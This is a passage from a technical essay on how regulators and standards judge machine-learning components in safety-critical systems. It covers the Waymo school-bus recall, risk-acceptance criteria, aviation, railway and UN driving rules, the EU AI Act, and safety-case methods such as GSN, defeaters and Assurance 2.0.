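Many organisations seem not to fully connect signals from a model's operation with records of how the model was made and with the people accountable for it. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies and found that current tools often detect or document isolated problems but rarely make these connections.

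### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo taxi did not stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo identified a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo had updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. Waymo filed a formal recall in December and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

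An earlier update may have introduced the fault. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers software releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, 5 November. A regression test with stopped school buses might have caught a fault introduced in the August release. However, Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, which suggests that at least some of the problem predated that release.

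The record after the fix is mixed. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 violations by early December. Five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates, though some of those five may have involved cars still running the old software. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations since the update.

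These figures show that the update did not fully fix the problem, though it may have reduced violations. Schools were open for roughly 13 weeks before 17 November and 7 weeks between then and late January. If the weekly rate had not changed, about 8 of the 24 violations would have come after the update. The probability of four or fewer at that rate is about 4 percent, and of five or fewer about 10 percent, so one uncounted violation would noticeably weaken the evidence of improvement. The calculation also ignores any change in how many buses the cars met.

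In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator found "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update of 17 November 2025, but the total is not public. A majority is weak evidence that the update failed, because the period after it was much longer, at about 35 school weeks compared with 13 before. At an unchanged rate, 73 percent of incidents would have happened after the update. If the true share were 60 percent, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 40 percent.

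Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding if the later incidents happened between November and March. But citations cover only violations that someone recorded and pursued, so their absence does not show that the cars always stopped.

At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to preliminary NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A fix to the driving software could work as intended and still not prevent this kind of failure, so the test of the fix has to count violations by the whole system, including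 its remote staff.

Data collection continued after Waymo declared the cars repaired. In December 2025, the company met the Austin district to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*. Waymo's case would have been stronger if it had tested the update on those variations before relying on it.

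Waymo probably has enough traffic to test its claim. It reports thousands of school-bus encounters a week and no collisions in the Austin incidents. At 3,000 encounters a week, ten school weeks without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than 1 bus in 10,000. Waymo would have to review every encounter, including those that led to no complaint, and publish the number of violations before and after each software update.

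## The rules by which regulators and standards accept a learned component

Even if Waymo showed that its cars illegally pass fewer than 1 school bus in 10,000, regulators would still have to decide whether that is safe enough. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context, based on the current state of the art. The tolerable level can therefore fall as technology improves, but the definition gives no number. Regulators and standards bodies use several criteria to set one, and the same system can meet one criterion and fail another.

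### Five criteria applied to one taxi

Suppose an operator wants to replace its driverless taxis with a cheaper model that has no radar. The current taxis cause 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, and the new ones would cause 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. Human drivers cause about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, based on RAND's national fatality rate and assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

| Criterion | Condition | Does the new taxi meet it? |
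|---|---|---|
| Fixed target rate | The rate of harm is below a set number, here 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour | No, its rate is ten times too high |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further reduction in risk would cost grossly more than it is worth | It depends on the price of radar |
| At least as safe as the existing system (GAMAB, from the French) | The new system causes no more harm overall than the one it replaces | No, it causes 25 percent more deaths |
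| Positive risk balance | The system causes less harm than human drivers | Yes, it causes 63 percent fewer deaths |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk is one that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances | It depends on how the deaths happen |

Under ALARP, whether a taxi is acceptable without radar can depend on the radar's price. Suppose that 1,000 new taxis each drive 5,000 hours a year for five years. Over those 25 million hours they would cause 2.5 deaths on average, and adding radar would halve that number. At $2,000 per taxi, radar costs $1.6 million for each death prevented, and a regulator who values preventing a death at $10 million would require it. At $100,000 per taxi, the cost rises to $80 million per death prevented, and the operator could argue that this is grossly disproportionate.

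Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on more than the total number of deaths. Suppose a driverless taxi is safer overall than a human driver, but half of the people it would kill are children stepping out from behind school buses, and a known software change would save them. Most people would call that risk unreasonable. The criterion of unreasonable risk can expose a dangerous flaw that an average hides, but two assessors may apply it differently.

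These verdicts also depend on knowing the death rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million hours without a death, more than the whole fleet would drive in its five years. Most rules for learned components therefore do not rely on a measured rate alone.

### Caps on criticality

One alternative is to keep learned components out of functions where failure would be worst. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the software part of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and verify. Standards for railways, process plants and machinery took the same position. ISO 26262 was an exception only because it did not mention AI.

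SAE International and EUROCAE, which issued the 2021 statement of concerns, are now writing an aviation standard specifically for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue covers only components at DAL C or below, or the corresponding levels for air traffic systems. It is also limited to supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, that do not adapt in use.

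The table shows what DAL C means. It uses the conventional limits for failures of large airliners, and the last column applies the 3/p rule to them.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
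| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier crew workload, perhaps with injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| E | None | None | None |

A hundred aircraft each flying ten hours a day would complete 300,000 hours in ten months, but they would need 82 years to complete the 30 million hours for DAL B. The cap therefore falls close to the point where testing can no longer support the required rate, although the committee does not give this as its reason.

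SAE International and EUROCAE say they want to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology and to introduce it in an "incremental and cautious" way. Excluding models that learn in use removes one source of uncertainty. The committee also treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Yet it accepts that safety in machine learning depends on performance thresholds and "error acceptance". The two positions are compatible only if "correct" means that the model's errors stay within an agreed limit.

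The cap applies to the item that contains the model, so a more critical function can still include a learned component. Under ARP4754, the guidelines for developing aircraft systems, designers can sometimes assign DAL C to one of two independent parts of a DAL A function if they develop the other part to DAL A. A learned runway detector could contribute to automatic landing if a conventional channel can prevent a catastrophe by itself. The designers would have to show that the two channels do not fail together, for example in fog.

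SAE International and EUROCAE have not yet published the standard. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The first issue excludes reinforcement learning, and a report on that subject is due in June 2027.

Railway standards are changing even more slowly. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* presents a draft amendment, released for comment in April 2026, to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The amendment adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. It encourages developers to explore AI in areas that are not safety-critical, and explains that the standard's table of architecture techniques does not directly apply to support tools, such as software that drafts test cases.

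For functions that trains rely on for safety, the draft lists four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving, even with techniques now under development. The first three follow from the incomplete specification and unreadable structure of learned models, and the fourth combines adversarial attacks with the models' lack of causal reasoning. The draft does not ban learned components from these functions, but the complete software must still reach the integrity level of the function it performs. While the four problems remain unsolved, this requirement has much the same effect as a cap.

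### The case for and against caps

A cap works like insurance against weaknesses that nobody has found. Suppose that a conventional warning system leaves 4 accidents per 10 million flights. A learned system would leave 2, but there is a probability q that it has an unknown weakness that causes 10 more. The expected number of accidents with the learned system is

2 + 10q

The learned system has fewer accidents on average if q is below 20 percent. If q is 10 percent, a cap that excludes the learned system results in one more accident per 10 million flights on average, but removes a 10 percent chance of 12 accidents instead of 4.

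For a new technology, nobody can measure q. The weakness would also be present in every aircraft that carries the model, so many of them could encounter it before the developers had a fix. These are good reasons to start with functions where a failure is less severe. Experience there could justify raising the cap later, although a good record in reading taxiway signs is weak evidence of how well a model would land an aircraft in fog.

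The main objection to a cap is that severe hazards are also where a better component could save the most lives. A cap does not account for how dangerous the existing system is. If the conventional warning system left 40 accidents instead of 4, and the learned one still left 2 without the weakness or 12 with it, the cap would lead to more deaths either way. The case for a cap is therefore weakest where conventional engineering performs badly, as it does at recognising pedestrians.

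Caps can also be too coarse. A cap based only on criticality treats a small braking network, whose outputs engineers can check by formal proof, the same as a large vision network. A cap's usefulness also depends on the quality of the hazard analysis that sets the level. Qualcomm's hands-off driving feature received no ASIL, so a cap based on ASIL would not have applied to it.

### Sorting by technology and use

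TR 5469 considers both the type of model and what the system uses it for. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) summarises its three technology classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology entirely with existing functional safety standards. Existing methods cover only part of the work for Class II and are not sufficient for Class III.

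Six usage levels, from A1 to D, describe the model's role. At A1, the model makes automated decisions within a safety function. At D, it is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designers have separated the two and controlled the model's behaviour. The levels in between include AI that engineers use as a development tool and AI that is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly. The technical report then rates the risk qualitatively for different combinations of class and level.

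Flehmig and colleagues apply the scheme to ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Their models use sensor readings to estimate how fast hydrogen is leaking and to forecast how the gas will spread. Operators in a control room see the forecast with its margin of error and can act early. If the hydrogen concentration becomes high enough to burn, a conventional controller shuts the operation down whatever the models predict. The researchers therefore assign the models to level D, where existing risk-reduction measures apply.

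This is a sensible design, but level D requires that the models have no effect on the safety function, and a forecast that people act on may affect it. Suppose the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands and operators normally let one leak a year reach it. If falsely reassuring forecasts lead them to let through two a year, the rate of uncontrolled leaks doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 per year. The forecast and the shutdown system also use the same sensors, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. A developer who claims level D should therefore measure how often the shutdown system has to act with and without the forecast. Flehmig and colleagues tested their models on hydrogen releases in an open-ended channel, not with operators on a ship.

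TR 5469 provides information but no requirements, which its successor, TS 22440, will add. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI used to develop or verify safety functions. Developers are to apply Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development.

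### Audited safety cases for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving that require manufacturers to present a safety case for an authority to review. The rules do not cap criticality or sort models by class. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers support their claims with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the rules do not prescribe a fixed set of tests. Regulators check whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Manufacturers must also have a safety management system covering the whole life of the product, monitor their vehicles in use and report significant safety events.

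The rules combine two of the criteria in the taxi example. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The second requirement is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding.

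How much stricter a benchmark based on careful drivers is depends on the share of road deaths that careless drivers cause. Suppose careless drivers cause 60 percent of deaths but account for only a small share of driving hours. Careful drivers would then cause about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and the new taxi, at 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, would just pass. If careless drivers cause 70 percent, the benchmark falls to about 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ and the taxi fails.

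The rules leave this choice largely to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that treats the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, using a model of a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour or a combination. No approach would rank above the others. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but two manufacturers could meet the same rule with different levels of safety. The drafters planned to submit a refined version of the guidance in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

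The same requirements have different legal force in different countries. UN Regulation No. 185 binds countries that apply it under a 1958 agreement, including Japan, South Korea and EU members, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong to a separate 1998 agreement, under which the rules serve as a template. Each of them uses its own procedures to decide whether to adopt the template, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that cannot adopt it tells the UN forum why.

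Reports conflict on when the rules take effect. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected January 2027, while WAM reported in June that they would take effect in about a month. The official's date is more credible for the binding regulation because he runs the secretariat of the working party that drafted it.

The EU already had similar rules for fully automated vehicles. These rules, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users throughout its lifetime. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA welcomes the UN rules but describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

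In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without them. Driverless taxis could meet the first aim but not the second if cheap rides drew passengers away from trains and added traffic. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

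### Weighing benefit against risk

Medical-device regulators accept considerable risk when patients can expect to gain more than they lose. Under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for these devices, a manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk and then reduces risks as far as its policy requires. If a remaining risk is too high and further reduction is impracticable, the manufacturer can show that the medical benefit outweighs it.

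Suppose that 200 of 10,000 emergency patients are having a stroke. Doctors working alone recognise 140 of them, and with a learned component they recognise 170. Treating the extra 30 saves 6 from death or disability. The component also leads doctors to give an unnecessary drug to 300 patients without a stroke, seriously harming 3 of them. The benefit outweighs the harm, even though doctors still miss 15 percent of strokes.

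This balance depends on the mix of patients. At a hospital where strokes are half as common, the component would save about 3 patients and still harm about 3. The manufacturer therefore has to specify where the device may be used and recalculate the balance when the mix changes.

Weighing benefits against risks is easier to defend in medicine than on the road. A patient who accepts the risk of a wrong diagnosis also has a chance of a better one, and a doctor can usually explain both. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk of being hit by a driverless taxi and don't benefit from the passenger's ride, although they do gain if driverless taxis reduce crashes overall.

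ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), or TS 24971-2, gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. It supplements ISO 14971 by covering risks specific to machine learning. It does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, so their manufacturers have to apply ISO 14971 without this guidance.

### European law on residual risk and human oversight

The EU AI Act covers many sectors and gives no numerical limit for residual risk. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of high-risk systems must reduce the overall risk to a tolerable level. They must also set metrics and probability thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and then test the system against them. Setting the thresholds beforehand prevents a provider from lowering them after seeing the results, but does not ensure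 that they are strict enough. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The Tempe crash showed that a person who is able to take control may not do so in time.

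Aircraft, cars and trains come under the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements only through their own sector laws. For aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The specifications address these requirements, starting with the aviation domains that the Act identifies, and could later extend to others. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety. Unlike EASA's guidance on learning assurance, the notice is a step towards rules that authorities can enforce.

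### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, the manufacturer's quality system or each individual unit.

Locherer and colleagues point out that "self-evolving" could describe any component that acquired its behaviour through training, or only one that keeps changing after installation. Suppose a trained person detector stops a robot arm when someone comes near, and the detector does not change after installation. It would need assessment by a notified body under the first reading, but might not under the second. The first reading is safer for now, since a model that never changes can still have weaknesses that its developer missed.

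A component that keeps learning is harder to approve because, as TR 5469 warns, its behaviour moves away from what was tested. The AI Act allows some changes without a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The FDA's change control plans work in much the same way.

There may also be too few notified bodies, and they lack agreed methods for assessing learned components. Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation mentions safety cases, although Locherer and colleagues recommend them and newer standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 require them. Existing test catalogues are poorly suited to learned components. In one conventional test, a protective sensor has to detect a black cylinder, but a network could learn to recognise it perfectly and still miss a person kneeling beside the machine. Locherer and colleagues suggest that certifiers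 could instead create representative test data that the manufacturer has never seen.

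## The safety argument and its weak points

The new UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to present a safety case, so their requirements, test results and mitigations must together support one conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds stop signs in fog". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

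### Goal-structuring notation

A missing step is hard to spot in 200 pages of prose, so developers often draw the argument as a diagram. Goal-structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, uses six main symbols.

| Element | Symbol | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim | The detector is accurate enough in bad weather |
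| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how a claim divides into sub-claims | Argue separately for rain, fog and glare |
| Solution | Circle | Points to evidence | Test report on foggy images |
| Context | Rounded box | Fixes what the claim refers to | Description of the ODD |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | States what the argument takes as true | Simulated haze looks like real fog |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Gives the reason for a choice | Each kind of weather affects the camera differently |

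Solid arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows link goals to their context and assumptions. A reviewer can start at the top and check at each solid arrow whether the items below give the goal enough support. *CoDefeater* (2024) explains that sub-claims in most safety cases support the parent claim without making it certain.

### A complete argument for a stop-sign detector

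ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The British standards body BSI has published a worked example of its use in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). The example uses the stop-sign detector to which Paterson and colleagues applied AMLAS, with the same three requirements on missed, false and misplaced detections.

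The top claim might read, "Within its ODD, the detector meets the safety requirements that the vehicle analysis assigned to it." Its context is the ODD, the design of the car and the three requirements. The strategy is to follow the development from the requirements to the final tests, which gives five sub-claims. The table summarizes the argument from Hawkins's description.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
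|---|---|---|
| The three requirements are strict enough for the car | Vehicle safety analysis, including a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles | The analysts used the right speeds, braking and number of signs; other work covers hardware faults |
| A mean average precision of 0.90 in all listed conditions satisfies the three requirements | Analysis linking the score to detection rates and distances | The score weights errors according to their effect on safety |
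| The data suit the task | About 52,000 images in 43 classes, checks on labels, counts by condition | German roads and a different camera are close enough to British use; synthetic weather is realistic |
| The developers chose a suitable model | Development log and internal tests of many candidates | Parameters learned for an autonomous truck suit this car |
| The chosen model meets its requirements | Tests on verification data that other people created | The verification images represent real use |

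For the third row, the team repaired the data by adding synthetic rain, removing German signs that do not exist in Britain, merging rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarding surplus speed-limit signs. For the last row, testers added difficult combinations, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model's score stayed above 0.90 until simulated haze reached a strength of 0.5.

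Every branch now ends in evidence, so the argument is complete in form. Its premises are still open to attack.

### Attacking the premises

The analysis covers signs that the detector misses, invents or misplaces. The car keeps detected objects in a database of limited size and has to merge or discard some of them. If the detector invents a sign in 1 percent of frames, at 30 frames per second it can add as many as 18 false signs a minute to the database. On a crowded street, these could displace real objects. None of the three requirements rules this out.

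One requirement is also badly worded. It states that where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the detector must report no sign in more than 99 percent of such frames. Read literally, the requirement would allow the detector to report a nonexistent sign in 98 percent of them.

The 80-metre detection distance depends on an unstated maximum speed. With the wet-road deceleration of 3 m/s² and half-second delay from the simplex example, a car can stop within 80 metres only if it is travelling at 74 km/h or less. At 97 km/h, the limit on many rural roads in Britain, it needs 133 metres. The first sub-claim therefore fails on those roads unless the car slows down or gets an earlier warning from another source.

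As with the taxiway signs, a per-frame figure does not limit how many signs the car never detects. If the vehicle analysis permits one missed sign in 100, a detector that finds 95 of them in every frame and never finds the other five meets the per-frame requirement but misses five times as many signs as the analysis permits.

The data premise is even weaker. Removing German signs still leaves British ones missing, and British regulations define far more than 43 signs. Germans drive on the right, so most roadside signs appear on the opposite side of the image from where they would in Britain. Hawkins argues that the two cameras are comparable because their performance is similar and their resolution is identical. But the data requirement also covers where the camera is mounted, which the validation result does not address.

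Another requirement is that the data include samples of every viable combination of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The levels listed for these features give 1,728 combinations. If the 52,000 images were spread evenly over the 43 classes, each class would have about 1,200, too few for even one image per combination. Some combinations are impossible, but synthetic images would have to fill the remaining gaps.

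The haze test may even refute the claim it is meant to support. The model has to reach 0.90 in fog up to the level "high", but it does so only up to a haze strength of 0.5. If high fog corresponds to 0.7, the model fails the requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report any conditions in which a component misses its requirements. The car's designers could then restrict its use to lighter fog, as Hawkins suggests, but they would need a way to detect when the fog was too thick.

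The designers might argue that a map of stop signs backs up the detector. The map is a good safeguard for permanent signs, since fog does not affect it. But the map and the detector may both miss a hand-held "Stop" board at roadworks, because the map does not list the board and the training images may not include one. The designers therefore have to measure how often the map catches signs that the detector misses, as with the correlated channels described earlier.

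A safety argument that is sound at release can later become invalid, for example if the country introduces a new sign or the manufacturer changes the camera. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, any change to what goes into training is likely to require complete revalidation of the model. Even the order of the training data can alter the trained model. A new camera leaves the model unchanged but may make the old test images irrelevant.

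### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what they attack:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim is false, such as a test in which the detector fails in thick fog.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, such as simulated haze that looks unlike real fog.
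- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference, as when five signs in 100 go undetected although the per-frame requirement is met.

Engineers have always raised doubts about safety arguments, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that they often do so only implicitly. If nobody writes a doubt down, a later reviewer cannot tell whether the developers resolved it or never thought of it.

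Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to a method they call Assurance 2.0. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), observes that safety cases have worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Under the method, developers should make each step of the argument deductive where they can, so that the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are.

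This exposes gaps in the argument. Meeting the requirements on missed, false and misplaced signs makes the detector safe only if no other kind of error matters, so the developer has to add and support the claim that no other kind does. The limited object database would be a defeater for that claim. Adding the claim does not reduce the doubt, but it lets a reviewer see where the doubt lies.

The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, approach it from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, examination through challenge and response, and residual risks. The developers could refute the doubt raised by the haze result by showing that real fog in the ODD never exceeds a strength of 0.5, or they could restrict the car to lighter fog. If they could do neither, they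 would have to record the doubt as a residual risk and justify accepting it.

The last option is easy to abuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day. For illustration, the paper assumes that the remaining doubt is minor because it concerns how soon monitoring detects an attack, not whether it does. But the one-day limit is part of the claim, so a doubt about timing is a doubt about whether the claim is true. The paper also notes that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how strong evidence must be and leaves practitioners to set one.

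### Putting a number on confidence

The simplest way to score confidence in a safety argument is to count how many doubts, called "defeaters", have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probability", which records eight resolved defeaters out of ten as 8|10. Resolving another defeater should increase confidence, but the score does not define by how much. A team that thought of three defeaters and resolved them all scores 3|3, while a team that found 40 and resolved 38 scores 38|40, although the second team probably knows its system better. The score also does not reflect the severity of the two open defeaters, which could be trivial or fatal.

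Other methods assign a probability to each claim and combine them. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident in each of the five sub-claims about the stop-sign detector. Multiplying gives 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, for all five. If the developers split the same argument into 50 finer claims and the assessor is equally confident in each, the product falls to 8 percent. The more detailed argument looks almost worthless, even if it is easier to check.

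Multiplying the five confidence figures is right only if the doubts are independent. Confidence in the whole is 95 percent if one flaw in the data would falsify all five sub-claims and nothing else could, and 75 percent if the doubts never overlap. The five figures alone are not enough to determine where the answer lies between these limits.

When two lines of argument support the same claim, multiplying their doubts understates the remaining doubt if they share a weakness. Suppose that a test result and a simulation each leave a 5 percent doubt, and either would be enough if sound. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.25 percent. But if both rely on the same recordings, and there is a 3 percent chance that a flaw in the recordings invalidates both, the remaining doubt is at least 3 percent, twelve times as much.

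The calculation also leaves out any doubt about claims that nobody wrote down. For example, the 77 percent for the detector does not account for the crowded object database.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a calculation that accounts for how dependent or diverse the sub-claims are and how each one removes concerns about its parent. This addresses the main fault of plain multiplication, though someone still has to judge the dependence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates their earlier position that no single measurement can capture confidence.

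Even a sound confidence figure is not a failure rate, because a small chance of a serious flaw, such as the glare missing from the simulator, can account for most of the expected failure rate.

### Moving the claim from the model to the system

British nuclear regulators normally expect developers to justify safety software both by showing that it was produced to a high standard and by having it checked independently. In a study, the safety consultancy Adelard finds both justifications weaker for learned components, because developers have no settled good practice to follow in training and independent testers can do little but treat the model as a black box. Adelard concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, a learned component cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software.

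It therefore recommends building the argument around the whole system, including its operators, and offers three alternative top claims. The last column below shows how each applies to the stop-sign detector.

| Claim | What the developer has to show | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| The system can tolerate the component's failures | No possible output leads to a hazard | Fails, since the car could drive through a junction |
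| Other parts of the system prevent the hazard | They detect the failure and recover in time | Plausible for permanent signs on a good map |
| The benefits outweigh the remaining risk | The risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and the component prevents greater ones | Needs a comparison with driving without the detector |

Different hazards in one system may need different claims. If the claim is that the system tolerates the component's failures, Adelard points out that a random number generator could also meet it, provided all its possible outputs were harmless. A developer who makes this claim still has to explain why the learned component is better than a conventional one.

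The study also advises developers not to rely heavily on monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, and not to treat a model's confidence value as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. The advice on confidence values is right for raw scores, but goes too far if it also rules out a confidence threshold whose error rate testers have measured on independent cases.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes starting with components that have minimal effect on safety, such as software that predicts maintenance needs. Deployment would then move to components whose outputs other equipment can limit, then to ones that are hard to monitor but whose failures have tolerable consequences, and finally to safety-critical uses. Even the first group needs an argument that the component does not interfere with safety functions, because frequent false alarms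 could overload operators. The route map rests on analysis and earlier research, so its recommendations still need trials.

Lee and colleagues, mostly at the Australian research agency CSIRO, address a wider range of AI systems, especially generative ones. They identify three ways these systems break the classical safety case. Developers discover some capabilities only after training, testers may have no correct answers to compare the system's outputs with, and an outside supplier may update the model in ways the owner can't control. They offer templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and patterns for recurring problems such as updates.

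A frozen stop-sign detector avoids much of this, because people can label signs and the manufacturer decides when to update. Its reused truck parameters are a partial exception. Adelard warns that pre-trained models often lack a record of their training data and could contain accidental or malicious backdoors. Hawkins justifies the reuse on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar, which does not address that risk.

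For cases where no correct answers exist, Lee and colleagues describe arguments that a system is no worse than an existing one. The strength of such an argument depends on the baseline, so matching an existing system that nobody ever assessed establishes little about safety.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to explain away the rest. She prefers hazard analysis aimed at showing how the system could be unsafe.

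The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had failed to recognise the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct. They had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, which made the work a paperwork exercise.

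The usual safeguard is an independent assessor, who has less reason to defend the system but may see only what the developer chose to include. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that firm too. An assessor of the stop-sign detector would need the raw images and the authority to order new tests, because the developer describes the different camera as comparable in the safety argument.

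*Assurance 2.0* tries to counter the bias by making the search for defeaters part of the work. Developers or assessors can write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. Some researchers have tried using language models to suggest defeaters, an approach *CoDefeater* examines in two case studies. A model might suggest the roadworks board that the team forgot. It could also produce a long list of trivial doubts, and resolving those would make a case look more thorough than it is.

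### Claims that operation can disprove

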